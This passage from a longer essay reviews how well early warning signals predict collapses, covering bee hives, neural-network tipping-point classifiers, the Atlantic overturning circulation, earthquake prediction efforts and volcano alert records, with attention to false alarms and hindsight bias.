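Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the infested hives, as the theory predicts, but they also rose in healthy hives. The falling mean did slightly better than either. Ten hives give only about 25 pairs to compare, so one unusual hive could change a score by around 0.2. With scores this imprecise, the score of 0.32 does not show that falling variance is a warning sign.

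The researchers used these same ten hives to choose the threshold for mean temperature that best separated infested hives from treated ones, and counted an alarm once the trend had stayed above it for five days. With readings every 20 minutes, the alarm went off in all ten hives. The median date was 20 September in the infested hives and 23 September in the healthy, treated ones. With daily averages, the alarm went off in all five healthy hives but not in two of the infested ones.

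Part of the problem was that temperature did not reliably track the number of bees. In some hives the temperature stayed stable while the number of bees fell, and in others the temperature fell while the number held steady or grew. The temperature fluctuations were also strongly correlated over time, unlike the noise assumed in the standard derivation. Infestation and collapse almost coincided in these hives, so even an excellent score might only have shown that the monitor could detect mites. A larger study would need colonies that collapse for different reasons.

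### Classifiers trained on simulated tipping points

Variance and autocorrelation each measure one simple property of a record, so they may miss other signs of an approaching transition. *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points* (Bury, Sujith and colleagues, 2021) trained a neural network to learn such signs from simulations. The researchers generated random pairs of equations, simulated the ones that led to a bifurcation, and added runs that never reached one. The network learned to recognise three types of bifurcation, as well as runs without one. Many systems behave alike near a bifurcation, so the researchers expected the network to work on systems it had not seen.

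They tested the network on three mathematical models and three sets of real data, and it clearly beat both standard signals in six of eight comparisons. But they chose the real data sets because earlier researchers had reported slowing down in them. This is close to the selection that Boettiger and Hastings warn against, so the results give little indication of how the network would do on unselected records.

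*Machine learning methods trained on simple models can predict critical transitions* (Deb, Sidheekh and colleagues, 2022) similarly reported that a network called EWSNet reliably predicted real transitions in climate and ecology. In O'Brien and colleagues' lake study, it was correct about 41% of the time. One version detected 92% of the transitions in monthly data but had a false-alarm rate of 80%. At those rates, 83% of its alarms across all 286 series would be false, which is little better than flagging series at random, since 85% of them were harmless. Another version, which differed in how the researchers scaled the training data, detected only 12% of the transitions. Three of EWSNet's developers co-wrote the lake study, which makes the poor result more credible. The developers recommend tuning the network to each lake, but the researchers did not do this because they wanted to know whether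 it worked without tuning.

Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems*, testing several classifiers on 15 datasets, most of them simulated. The network by Bury and colleagues had an average AUROC of 0.60, against 0.57 for rising variance. It did very well on some simulated bifurcations, scoring 0.97 on a model of harvesting. But it scored 0.10 on a rate-induced collapse of an ocean-circulation model, nearly always rating the harmless runs as more dangerous than the runs that collapsed. Zhuge, Li and Chen (2025) had presented their classifier, in *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points*, as working on systems outside its training data. It averaged 0.44 on the simulated datasets, even though it was the only classifier that received the changing outside conditions directly.

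The comparison somewhat favored TipPFN, the network built by Sevinchan and colleagues. The older networks need at least 500 measurements, but they were given records of at most 128, stretched or padded to fit. TipPFN could also use extra variables with information about outside conditions.

TipPFN can use example records from the system it is monitoring, labelled with how close the system was to its tipping point. Its average AUROC was 0.84 with two examples, 0.78 with one and 0.66 with none. On the three datasets that included real observations, it scored between 0.44 and 0.53 without examples. The network was therefore least reliable when it had no examples, as would be the case before a system's first collapse.

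Simulated examples may sometimes substitute for real ones. One of those three datasets follows populations of water fleas that die out. On it, TipPFN's score rose from 0.50 with no examples to 0.83 with two, and examples from a matching simulation helped about as much as real ones. This approach requires a simulation that can reproduce the collapse before anyone has seen it happen. On recordings from before epileptic seizures, examples made no difference, and every method performed close to chance.

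### Warnings about the Atlantic Ocean

The most consequential use of these signals today is the attempt to predict a future collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, the system of currents that carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth. Simulations and records of ancient climate suggest that it can switch abruptly from a strong state to a weak one, but no one has measured such a switch as it happened.

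Ocean observations show signs of declining stability in the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC), but the most detailed climate models do not consistently show them. Either the models miss a real danger or researchers are reading too much into the observations. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) finds slowing-down signals in the eastern part of the North Atlantic's subpolar region in both observations and models, but the two agree only when the simulated warming exceeds the goal of the Paris climate agreement. The paper infers that the models make the circulation too stable, and that the real one could reach a tipping point much earlier than they suggest.

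That inference holds only if slowing down in one region means that the whole circulation is near collapse. If the circulation can settle at several strengths, slowing down could also occur before a small step from one to the next. *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (2025) addresses how to tell these cases apart.

Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) review such forecasts in *From trends to optimized forecasts*. They point out that it is often unclear how to check whether a system meets the standard method's requirements. They also argue that a prediction's skill can't be measured without a timescale. A forecaster has to say that the system will tip within a fixed period, so that the forecast can turn out wrong. A warning that the Atlantic circulation could tip "much earlier" than the models suggest gives no such period. Even a dated forecast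 would produce only one result, because there is only one Atlantic circulation.

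## What did the search for earthquake precursors find?

Seismologists have far more chances to check a forecast than oceanographers do. About 400 earthquakes of magnitude 5.5 or more occur worldwide each year, so a few years of public forecasts can show that a method doesn't work. According to Science Friday's *The Rise And Fall Of Earthquake Prediction*, the US Geological Survey requires a prediction to specify the date, time, place and magnitude. No method has met that standard reliably, although in 1975 many seismologists believed that one soon would.

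### Haicheng and Tangshan

On 4 February 1975 a magnitude 7.3 earthquake hit Haicheng, in north-eastern China, after officials had ordered people to leave their homes. It killed 2,041 people. USGS considered 100,000 casualties would have been normal, given the freezing weather and dense population.

*Earthquake Prediction*, a history in *EARTH* magazine, traces the warning to 1974, when China's National Earthquake Bureau concluded that a major earthquake would strike the region within two years. The bureau added instruments and trained more than 100,000 volunteers to look for cloudy wells and strange animal behaviour. A minor earthquake followed in December, 70 kilometres north of Haicheng, and then a swarm of small ones in early February. The evacuation was well under way by 2 p.m. on 4 February, and the earthquake came at 7:36 that evening. *Historic Earthquakes*, an archived web page,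 dates the evacuation order to 3 February, so the lead time was between several hours and a day and a half.

The warning had a weaker basis than its success suggests. Scholz (1997) recalls in *What Ever Happened to Earthquake Prediction?* that a US team visited in 1976 and attributed the success to an unusually pronounced series of foreshocks (smaller earthquakes that precede a larger one nearby) and to public hysteria during the Cultural Revolution. According to Nautilus' *The Last of the Earthquake Predictors* (2016), Cao Xianqing, the seismologist behind the warning, later admitted relying partly on foreshocks but mostly on a book that said heavy autumn rains would bring a winter earthquake. Some residents refused to leave because earlier alarms had been false. Nobody seems to have published a count of those alarms, so the false-alarm ratio is unknown.

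Seventeen months later, on 28 July 1976, an earthquake at Tangshan killed more than 240,000 people. The same national programme was monitoring the region but issued no comparable warning.

Sornette, Mearns and Wheatley (2020), in *Revisiting the predictability of the Haicheng and Tangshan earthquakes*, argue that the programme had enough data to predict the Tangshan earthquake. Its observers had recorded many kinds of unusual readings, including radon in wells, electric currents in the ground and stress in the soil. The readings confused seismologists at the time because they were scattered over a huge area. Some radon anomalies shortly before the earthquake were more than 400 kilometres away. Sornette and colleagues ignored the differences between the readings and counted the anomalies. The yearly totals for the last four years before the earthquake were 8, 15, 25 and 102. They concluded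 from a mock real-time experiment that such a count could give a few days' warning.

The test was retrospective, and Sornette and colleagues document a serious flaw in the list of anomalies. A Chinese scientist published the list five years after the earthquake, and it appears to leave out stations where nothing unusual happened. It includes 13 stations with anomalous ground currents, but an official map shows 41 stations, 15 of them without an anomaly. There is also no comparable list for years and regions without a large earthquake, and a drought before Tangshan could have affected the wells. The rising count could be a real precursor, or it could reflect the drought or a compiler who searched hardest in the months before a date he already knew.

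### Waiting at Parkfield

American seismologists were optimistic for theoretical reasons too. In 1973 Scholz and two colleagues proposed that stressed rock cracks and expands before it breaks, which would explain many reported precursors. In 1976 the US National Research Council concluded that prediction might be possible within ten years in well-instrumented areas.

USGS chose Parkfield, a hamlet on California's San Andreas Fault, for the main test. Six earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had occurred there since 1857, on average 22 years apart, most recently in 1966. According to USGS, the seismologists Bakun and Lindh predicted in 1985, with 95% confidence, that the next would come by 1993. Five intervals were weak support for that much confidence, especially since the last two had lasted 12 and 32 years.

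Researchers installed instruments around the fault at Parkfield to measure ground movement, water levels, electrical resistivity, magnetic fields and chemical changes. They also agreed in advance which combinations of signals would trigger which level of alert, and whom to notify. This made the experiment a prospective test of precursors, even if the earthquake did not come when predicted.

The earthquake came in 2004, eleven years after the prediction window had closed. The seismologist Susan Hough, quoted in Nautilus, said the instruments "recorded nothing out of the ordinary" beforehand. The fault didn't begin to creep, and the large foreshock that scientists expected never came. David Schaff of Columbia University later searched the recordings for a subtler sign, a change in the speed of the faint waves that constantly pass through the ground. Volcanologists had seen such waves slow down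 in the weeks before two eruptions. Thirteen seismometers within 20 kilometres of the epicentre allowed Schaff to measure the waves' speed day by day, but he found no significant change before the earthquake. He concluded that any change was too small, too brief or in the wrong place for him to detect.

One magnitude 6 earthquake can't rule out precursors to larger ones. But Parkfield is better evidence than a long list of precursors identified only after the earthquakes, because the researchers chose the place, instruments and alert rules before they knew the outcome.

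Some apparent precursors turned out to be equipment faults. John Filson, who ran the USGS earthquake office in the late 1970s, told *EARTH* that researchers would phone him to report a big signal and demand that he act. One of them explained, when he called back a few days later, that a capacitor had burnt out. A widely discussed magnetic signal before the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake near San Francisco also came from a malfunctioning sensor, according to a 2009 analysis.

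### Places without dates

Parkfield did produce one partial success, from a map of where the fault was under most stress. The method uses the Gutenberg–Richter law, log₁₀N = a − bM, where N is the number of earthquakes of magnitude M or more. A region has ten times as many earthquakes above magnitude 4 as above magnitude 5 if b is 1, but only four or five times as many if b is 0.65. Laboratory experiments link a low b to high stress, so seismologists can roughly estimate stress from the mix of small and large earthquakes.

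A b-value map of Parkfield appeared seven years before the 2004 earthquake. *Advance identification of where the 2026 Kumamoto earthquake would begin* (Nanjo, Rundle and colleagues, 2026) reports that the areas with low values contained 99% of the slip. The map did not show where the rupture would start, and its authors were surprised when the rupture started at the southern end.

Nanjo and colleagues describe a more recent forecast of their own. After large earthquakes near Kumamoto, Japan, in 2016, b-values rose along the faults that had broken but fell in the middle of the neighbouring Hinagu fault zone. In September 2019 the researchers said at a press conference that a future rupture was more likely to start there than elsewhere on these faults. On 28 July 2026 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake began 2.9 kilometres outside the rectangle they had drawn on the map. It started 16 kilometres down,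 inside the volume of low b-values, but they drew the vertical section showing this only after the earthquake.

They made the forecast before the earthquake, which is rare in this field. Most reports of low b-values before a great earthquake, including those for Sumatra in 2004 and Tohoku in 2011, were made afterwards. The match could still have been luck. The rectangle measured about 19 by 11 kilometres, on a fault zone about 80 kilometres long. A rupture starting at a random point along the zone would have had very roughly a one-in-four chance of starting as close to the rectangle as this one did.

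The forecast also gave no date. Nanjo and colleagues write that the b-value doesn't indicate when an earthquake will come, and this one took seven years. They now expect the next rupture to start about 20 kilometres along the fault, at a bend where the 2026 rupture stopped. Knowing the location helps a city decide which buildings to strengthen, but not when to evacuate them.

### A simple rule that beats chance

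In the 1980s three Greek physicists, Varotsos, Alexopoulos and Nomicos, began issuing earthquake predictions based on electrical signals in the ground. The predictions became known by the physicists' initials, VAN, and a dispute over them filled a journal issue in 1996. Luen and Stark (2008), in *Testing earthquake predictions*, note that the participants could not even agree on how many earthquakes VAN had predicted. Some thought the predictions were too vague to count, or suspected that parts of them had changed after the event.

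The more lasting disagreement was over what "better than chance" should mean. Researchers often test a set of predictions by holding them fixed and shuffling the times of the earthquakes. If the predictions match the real record much better than they match the shuffled records, they conclude that the method works.

Luen and Stark explain why this conclusion can be wrong. Earthquakes cluster in time, so one earthquake raises the chance of another nearby. A forecaster who has just seen an earthquake can use this to time an alarm without knowing anything about electrical signals. Shuffling the earthquake dates destroys the clusters. It also leaves each alarm in place when the earthquake that prompted it moves, although the forecaster would have raised different alarms if the earthquakes had come at different times.

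To demonstrate the problem, Luen and Stark built a deliberately crude predictor. After every earthquake above a chosen magnitude, anywhere in the world, it raises an alarm for another within 50 kilometres and 21 days. Many of the earthquakes it catches are aftershocks, which are smaller earthquakes that follow a large one and are easy to predict. Luen and Stark therefore also calculated results for only the earthquakes with no larger one nearby in the preceding 21 days. The table shows their results for 2000–2004.

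| | Magnitude 5.5 or more | Magnitude 5.8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 2,013 | 996 |
| Earthquakes predicted, all | 320 | 114 |
| Earthquakes predicted, none that followed a larger one | 85 | 29 |
| Best result in 1,000 shuffled records, none that followed a larger one | 48 | 19 |

At both magnitudes, the crude rule predicted earthquakes better on the real record than on any of the 1,000 shuffled records, a result that is highly statistically significant by the usual standard.

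Yet it would be a poor alarm system. At magnitude 5.5, it raised roughly 23 false alarms for each earthquake it predicted, though the ratio is approximate because alarms can overlap, and it missed 96% of the earthquakes. Smaller foreshocks give similar odds. In southern California, a larger earthquake soon follows roughly 6% of shocks of magnitude 3 or more, so an alarm after every such shock would be false about 16 times for each success.

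The rule looks even better by probability gain than by the shuffling test. The alarms covered at most 0.036% of the combined area and time (the Earth's surface over the five years), so catching 4% of the earthquakes gives a gain of more than 100. Much of that gain comes from raising alarms in places where earthquakes are common anyway. In the most favourable shuffled record, the same alarms still caught 48 earthquakes.

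Luen and Stark conclude that a method has little value unless it beats a simple rule of this kind. They compare the rule to forecasting that tomorrow's weather will be like today's, which any useful meteorologist should improve on. Yan Kagan had already applied such an automatic rule to the VAN predictions. Stark compared the predictions with a version of the rule in which a biased coin toss after each earthquake determines whether to raise an alarm.

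The objection applies well beyond VAN. The developers of the M8 and MSc algorithms reported that these had predicted four of the five earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more around the Pacific between 1992 and 1997, using alarms that lasted five years. They calculated that the chance of doing as well by luck was less than 1%, but they ignored the tendency of earthquakes to cluster. The algorithms may still contain useful information, but the calculation cannot separate its effect from that of clustering.

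An AI agent's failures may cluster too, since an agent that has misunderstood its task is likely to make several mistakes in a row. Anyone testing a monitor could compare it with a rule that raises an alarm after every minor error.

### Are reliable alarms impossible?

By 1997 Robert Geller, a seismologist at the University of Tokyo, had concluded in a review of the field that earthquake prediction was "effectively impossible". One reason was that decades of searching had produced no precursor that others could use reliably. Another was that a great earthquake starts as a small one, and whether it stops or keeps growing may depend on fine details of stress and friction along many kilometres of fault, which nobody can measure at depth. If so, even perfect observation of the place where a rupture starts would not show how large the earthquake will become.

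Scholz disagreed. He thought his colleagues had dropped the subject too readily, after a few half-hearted tests on earthquakes of about magnitude 5. He had no doubt that many earthquakes have real precursors, and pointed to the many reported for the 1995 Kobe earthquake. But researchers found those after the earthquake, so the Kobe evidence has the same weakness as the Tangshan evidence. Scholz himself called it an open question whether anyone could use precursors to predict earthquakes.

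Laboratory work is a better reply to Geller's physical argument. When researchers squeeze rock samples until they slip, the fault in the sample consistently slides slowly before it breaks, as it does in computer models. This slow phase lasts only about a microsecond, but it could last much longer on an uneven natural fault. If larger earthquakes start with more slow slip, instruments might detect it.

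Researchers have seen slow slip before some earthquakes, but they also routinely see it when no earthquake follows. When one does follow, the slip has often stopped well beforehand. Slow slip therefore doesn't yet distinguish dangerous cases from harmless ones. Seismologists can search thousands of past earthquakes for a more reliable sign, which is a large advantage over anyone trying to predict a new kind of failure.

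### The two hours before a rupture

In 2023 Quentin Bletery and Jean-Mathieu Nocquet looked for slow slip using GPS stations, which record small movements of the ground. They combined 3,026 station records from the 48 hours before 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more. For each record they calculated how the ground would move if the fault had started to slip where the earthquake later began. They multiplied this expected movement by the recorded one, which gives a positive number when the two point the same way, and added up the results, giving noisy stations less weight. The total rose over roughly the last two hours before the earthquakes, as it would if the faults had started to slip.

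Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard soon challenged the result. GPS stations in the same region share errors, such as those from small mistakes in assumed satellite orbits. When Bradley and Hubbard subtracted the movement common to most stations in a network, the two-hour signal disappeared, as Temblor's *Do earthquakes produce signals before they rupture?* reports.

Bletery and Nocquet (2024), in *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?*, confirmed this for the 31 earthquakes with enough distant stations to estimate the shared error. They also found that the shared movement on its own produced a similar rise. To defend the 2023 signal, they added an artificial slip signal to real noise and showed that the same correction could erase it. With noise from other periods, however, the correction usually made the artificial signal easier to see, which makes it harder to argue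 that the 2023 signal was real and the correction erased it.

Bletery and Nocquet's other arguments are stronger. They estimated from past records that shared noise had well under a 1% chance of producing such a rise just before the earthquakes. The signal was also largest when they assumed slip at the right place and in nearly the right direction. But it weakened greatly when they removed the three earthquakes that counted most, which supplied 28% of the records. They accept that the tests do not settle the question.

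Even if the signal is real, it cannot serve as an alarm with present instruments. The researchers aligned every record to the known time of an earthquake and used its known location and direction of slip, none of which a monitor would have in advance. They also combined records from 90 earthquakes because they thought the slip before any single one was too faint to detect.

### From alarms to probabilities

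A yes-or-no alarm can do harm even when it comes from outside mainstream science. In 1980 a scientist at the US Bureau of Mines predicted a huge earthquake in Lima, Peru, for around 28 June 1981. An official US council rejected the prediction, and Filson flew to Lima to reassure people on television. There was no earthquake, but the embassy's local staff had already gone home to their families.

Small earthquakes had shaken L'Aquila, in central Italy, for months when an official told residents that there was no danger. On 6 April 2009, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed about 300 people there. A court convicted the official and six scientists of manslaughter in 2012, but an appeal court later cleared the scientists. An international commission set up by the Italian government recommended that authorities regularly publish the probability of a large earthquake, even when it is low.

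A burst of small earthquakes can make a large one many times more likely and still leave its probability at 1% or less. Seismologists can convey this by publishing the probability, but not by simply telling people to evacuate or that there is no danger.

Japan publishes earthquake probabilities over decades as well as days. Before the 2026 Kumamoto earthquake, its Earthquake Research Committee used the intervals between past ruptures to estimate that the central part of the Hinagu fault zone had up to a 6% chance of rupturing within 30 years, and the southern part up to 16%.

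Japan's government issues short-term advisories after certain large earthquakes. The first for the Nankai Trough, a fault system off the country's southern coast, followed a magnitude 7.1 earthquake in August 2024. Officials put the chance of a great earthquake in the next week at about one in several hundred, several times the usual level. Some resorts closed their beaches and some trains ran more slowly, but no great earthquake came.

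Not every earthquake near the trough leads to such a warning. On 8 November 2026, a magnitude 5.7 earthquake injured more than 20 people in central Japan. Experts considered it very unlikely to set off a great earthquake immediately, but warned that equally strong shaking was possible within a week (林, 2026, *日本中部規模5.7地震 愛知縣震度達5強近30年首見*).

A second system, prompted by a magnitude 7.2 foreshock two days before the 2011 Tohoku earthquake, covers the coast of northern Japan. Under this system, which began in December 2022, the government advises people there to prepare for a possible larger earthquake after any earthquake of magnitude 7 or more in the area. It puts the chance of a larger one in the following week at about one in 100. It issued the first advisory on 9 December 2025, after a magnitude 7.5 earthquake, and the second on 20 April 2026, after a magnitude 7.7 earthquake. No great earthquake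 occurred in the week after either advisory.

These outcomes are almost no evidence about whether the stated probability is right. If each advisory has a 1% chance of being followed by a great earthquake, there is a 98% chance that none will follow two advisories. Even after 100 advisories, there is a 37% chance that none will have occurred.

The advisory's fixed period at least prevents officials from counting a later earthquake as a success. J-CAST ニュース's *岩手県沖の空白エリアに「応力」が蓄積 地震発生の「切迫性は徐々に高まってきている可能性」専門家が警鐘* (2026) reports a magnitude 7.2 earthquake off the same coast on 25 June 2026. That earthquake does not count as a successful warning because it came two months after the April advisory and was smaller than the earthquake that had prompted the advisory.

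The city of Rikuzentakata surveyed 1,000 adults about the April advisory, and 47% replied. 菅野 (2026), in *認知度は58％まで向上 北海道・三陸沖後発地震注意情報 市がアンケート結果公表*, reports that 34% had checked emergency supplies and 30% had checked evacuation routes, while 31% had done nothing. Only six people used the shelter the city opened on the first night. Still, 90% thought the advisories necessary. People who replied may care more about earthquakes than those who didn't, but the answers suggest that residents will tolerate an alarm that is nearly always false if they have to do little in response.

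The head of the city's disaster office, Yoshio Nakamura, expects people to get used to advisories that aren't followed by a major earthquake. He is watching whether they make a habit of checking their preparations each time or start to assume they can safely do nothing.

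## How reliable are eruption warnings, and do they carry over to new volcanoes?

Eruptions should be easier to forecast than earthquakes because most of them begin with magma (molten rock) rising through kilometres of crust, which can take from hours to months. The rising magma cracks rock, pushes up the ground and gives off gas, and instruments can record all of this. *Volcanic crisis reveals coupled magma system at Santorini and Kolumbo* lists several eruptions that followed such changes, including those of Miyake-jima in Japan in 2000 and Kīlauea in Hawaii in 2018. Volcanologists also know where to put their instruments, whereas the next large earthquake could start almost anywhere along a long fault.

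Magma can stop before it reaches the surface. On 27 January 2025, an intense swarm of earthquakes began near the Greek island of Santorini and lasted more than 30 days. The authorities declared a state of emergency, but no eruption followed.

Steam-driven eruptions are harder to forecast. They happen when hot water and gas trapped near the surface burst out, sometimes without fresh magma. One killed about 60 people on Mount Ontake in Japan in 2014.

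### Alerts before 194 eruptions

Many volcano observatories publish an alert level, a number or colour that summarises how restless a volcano is. Between 1990 and 2013, observatories in 11 countries kept continuous records of these levels through 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes. They raised the alert before only 19% of the eruptions. In 39% the alert never changed, and in another 39% it went up only after the eruption had begun. In the few remaining cases, they raised the alert but lowered it too soon.

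Of all the alerts that observatories issued, 33% had no eruption. This figure understates the false-alarm ratio because the total includes alerts issued during an eruption, which cannot be false. The published percentages imply that about 59 alerts had no eruption and 38 were still in force when one began, so roughly six in ten alerts raised in advance were false in the sense used for earthquakes.

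The volcanologists who compiled these records still count the alerts without an eruption as appropriate, because they read the reports from each episode and found that the alerts matched the volcano's condition. Most alert levels describe what a volcano is doing now, so an observatory that raises the level when magma moves and lowers it when the magma stalls is right both times. Some magma stalls just short of the surface, and *Understanding and forecasting sudden explosive eruptions* argues that people need a warning in those cases too. If these alerts count as successes, 55% of all alerts were appropriate.

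That is a fair way to judge whether observatories interpret their instruments correctly, but it overstates how well they predict eruptions. If people leave home and no eruption follows, they have had a false alarm, regardless of what the magma was doing. The 55% also excludes periods of unrest for which observatories issued no alert, and nobody knows how many there were.

Observatories were more likely to raise the alert before larger eruptions. They did so before about 30% of eruptions that reached 3 or more on the Volcanic Explosivity Index (VEI), which runs from 0 to 8. Timely alerts were also more common at volcanoes with better instruments. Alerts came in time for 14% of eruptions at volcanoes with one or two seismometers nearby, and for 43% at those with three or four as well as satellite positioning and gas measurements.

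Volcanoes with many eruptions on record did not get timely alerts more often than those with few. This is mildly encouraging for anyone trying to predict a first failure, but volcanoes that erupt often tend to give fainter warning signs, which could hide any benefit of experience with past eruptions.

Caution may explain some of the missed warnings. Observatories were late or silent about 150 times and premature only five times, which suggests that they often waited for more certainty than they could get.

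### Why long-quiet volcanoes gave better warning in Alaska

Studying a single observatory avoids some of the differences between national alert systems. In *Alaska Volcano Observatory Alert and Forecasting Timeliness*, Cameron, Prejean and colleagues (2018) reviewed 53 eruptions at 20 volcanoes since 1989. Most of the researchers worked for the observatory, so they were judging their own record. They counted a forecast as successful if the observatory had issued a formal notice of unrest at any time before the eruption.

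| Eruptions | Forecast | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No working seismic network at the volcano | 2 of 32 | 6% |
| Working seismic network | 7 of 21 | 33% |
| Network, previous eruption less than 15 years earlier | 3 of 16 | 19% |
| Network, previous eruption more than 15 years earlier | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| Network, VEI 2 or less | 1 of 11 | 9% |
| Network, VEI 3 or more | 6 of 10 | 60% |

Cameron and colleagues report four successes out of four for long-quiet volcanoes, but they leave out a small steam explosion at Kanaga in 2012. There is a good physical reason to treat it separately, but they decided to do so after they knew the results. Even four successes in four attempts are statistically consistent with a true success rate of only 40%. The lead times for those four eruptions were 130 days, 19 days, 3 days and about 18 hours.

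Volcanoes that have been quiet for a long time give better warning because their channels have closed. New magma has to break rock to get out, and seismometers detect this. At a volcano that erupts every few years, the channel may stay hot and open. Pavlof has erupted seven times since the observatory opened in 1988, and the observatory did not forecast the start of any of them. Magma there can rise quickly without putting much pressure on the surrounding rock.

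The instruments' distance from the vent may explain part of the difference. The nearest seismometer at Pavlof is more than four kilometres from the vent, while the three volcanoes with a perfect record all have one within about 2.5 kilometres. But at Okmok in 2008, a dense network recorded less than two hours of clear warning earthquakes before a VEI 4 eruption, and the observatory issued its first notice after the eruption had started.

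So one of the Alaskan volcanoes with the most recorded eruptions was also among the hardest to forecast. Kasatochi is the opposite case. The observatory lists it as having been quiet for about 4,000 years, and it had no seismometers of its own. In 2008, earthquakes there grew strong enough for networks on other islands to record them. The largest reached magnitude 5.8, and the observatory issued a warning about 18 hours before the eruption. It could interpret these earthquakes without data from an earlier Kasatochi eruption because scientists had learned from other volcanoes what such earthquakes could mean.

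However, a long quiet period does not guarantee a warning. Fourpeaked had been quiet for about 11,000 years and also had no local monitoring network. The observatory issued its notice a day after the volcano's 2006 steam explosion.

In the same records, the observatory gave notice of unrest 24 times at monitored volcanoes that had not yet begun to erupt, and an eruption followed in seven cases, or 29%. This is an estimate of how often unrest leads to an eruption. It leaves out eruptions without detectable precursors, so it doesn't measure what share of eruptions the observatory would catch.

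The observatory often issues notices simply to report unrest, so Cameron and colleagues do not count the other 17 as failed forecasts. By their definition, its only false alarm was at the volcano Spurr in autumn 1992, when it announced that a large eruption was likely within 24 to 48 hours and none came.

### Days or hours ahead at Piton de la Fournaise

Piton de la Fournaise, on the French island of Réunion, erupts about twice a year on average, often enough for researchers to measure how many more false alarms come with a longer lead time. In *Predictability of Volcano Eruption*, Grasso and Zaliapin tested one of the simplest precursors, a rise in the number of small earthquakes, on the 15 eruptions between 1988 and 2001.

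Their rule counts the earthquakes of the last few days and raises an alarm if the count passes a threshold. The alarm lasts for a fixed period or until the eruption, whichever comes first. They tried counting periods and alarms of up to 30 days, and five days worked best for both. They then varied the threshold and plotted missed eruptions against time under alarm, a graph called an error diagram.

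At one threshold, the rule's alarms were on 20% of the time and caught 65% of the eruptions. Random alarms on for as long would have caught 20%, so the probability gain is about 3.3. But more than 90% of the rule's alarms were false.

The study covers about 4,780 days, and 20% of that time, or roughly 960 days, is spent under alarm. If each alarm lasts five days, there are about 190 alarms. Ten of them coincide with an eruption, and the other 180, or 95%, do not. A random five-day period has about a 1.6% chance of containing an eruption. During an alarm the chance rises to about 5%, so an eruption is more likely than usual but still improbable.

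Grasso and Zaliapin's test was retrospective. They chose the best settings using the same 15 eruptions on which they report the results, so the rule would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

They also had a difficult target, which was to predict the moment when magma starts to leave its underground reservoir, more than a day before lava appears. But in the final hours, the average earthquake rate jumps from fewer than 20 a day to more than 2,000 a day, and stays there until the lava comes out, on average four hours later. An alarm at 60 earthquakes a day would have preceded all 15 eruptions. Its false alarms would have been cases in which magma left the reservoir but never reached the surface.

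The Institut de physique du globe de Paris (IPGP), which runs the observatory on Réunion, has been testing an automatic alarm for the last hours before an eruption. It detects a faint, slow movement of the ground that appears when rising magma fractures rock. According to IPGP's *"Jerk", a promising new method for early warning of volcanic eruptions* (2025), a single seismometer eight kilometres from the summit is enough to pick up this movement. The system has run without supervision since April 2014 and sent alerts before 92% of the 24 eruptions up to 2023, from a few minutes to eight and a half hours ahead.

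These alerts are much stronger evidence than the earthquake-counting study because they went out before anyone knew the outcome. The system succeeded for 22 of 24 eruptions, which gives a 95% interval of about 73% to 99% for its success rate. Some alerts were not followed by an eruption, but other instruments confirmed each time that magma had moved underground. IPGP therefore regards the system as a perfect detector of magma movement, which does not make it a perfect predictor of eruptions.

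Human observers at the volcano also have an excellent record. *Reappraisal of gap analysis for effusive crises at Piton de la Fournaise* reports that the observatory anticipated 81 eruptions between 1979 and September 2021, which must be nearly all of them. So even a volcano that erupts often can give a usable warning a few hours ahead. But a method that works at one well-studied volcano may depend on local conditions. IPGP and its German partner, GFZ, planned to start looking for the same signal at Italy's Mount Etna in 2026.

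### A live trial at Whakaari

Whakaari, or White Island, is a volcano off the coast of New Zealand that was popular with tourists. On 18 November 2019, scientists raised its alert to level 2, the highest for a volcano that is not erupting. Two weeks later, they estimated an 8–14% chance of an eruption in the four weeks from 2 December. The volcano erupted on 9 December with 47 people on the island, 22 of whom died.

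The lower figure, 8%, was the median of the experts' estimates, so about half of them put the chance below that. Whakaari's average eruption rate since 2011 implies a chance of about 5% in any four-week period, or about 2% under a stricter definition of an eruption, closer to the one the experts used. The experts had therefore recognised that the danger was well above normal.

One eruption is not enough to judge whether the 8–14% estimate was right. The bigger limitation was that the estimate covered four weeks, so a tour operator couldn't have learned from it that 9 December was more dangerous than 3 December.

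An automatic system can update its forecast much more often. *Automatic precursor recognition and real-time forecasting of sudden explosive volcanic eruptions* (Dempsey, Cronin and colleagues, 2020) describes one that updates every ten minutes using a single seismometer. It calculates hundreds of properties of the last 48 hours of tremor, a restless volcano's continuous shaking, such as its average strength and how strongly it rises and falls every four hours. During training, statistical tests select the properties that differ between the two days before an eruption and other times. A hundred decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions about these properties, then predict whether an eruption will occur within 48 hours, and the system combines their predictions.

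To test the system, Dempsey and colleagues withheld each of Whakaari's five recent eruptive periods in turn and trained it on the other four. The system issued an alert whenever at least 80 decision trees predicted an eruption. It anticipated four of the five periods, and five of the seven individual eruptions. The alert for the 2019 eruption came 17 hours ahead.

The Whakaari system issued 58 alerts in nine years, which covered 8.5% of the time. Only five contained an eruption, so 91% were false. The earthquake-counting rule on Réunion had a similar false-alarm ratio, but it caught a slightly smaller share of eruptions and spent more than twice as much time under alarm.

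Dempsey and colleagues also built a deliberately bad system to show how misleading hindsight can be. They chose two promising properties by hand and set the thresholds using every eruption on record. This system issued just 12 alerts and caught six of the seven eruptions, so half of its alerts were correct. These results looked better than the other system's, but the researchers expected it to do very poorly on new eruptions because they had fitted it so closely to the old ones.

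Their main test also involved some hindsight. They had chosen the 48-hour window because it worked well on the available data, and they knew about every eruption when they designed the system. In a stricter test, they trained the system only on eruptions that came before the one it had to predict. It still predicted the eruptions of October 2013 and December 2019, but training on the August 2012 eruption alone was not enough for it to predict the next one, in August 2013.

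The period the system missed, in April 2016, was unlike the others. Studies of the ejected rock suggest that trapped groundwater exploded without any new magma or gas from below. The tremor beforehand was also weak. A system trained on a volcano's past eruptions can only recognise signs that resemble those that preceded them.

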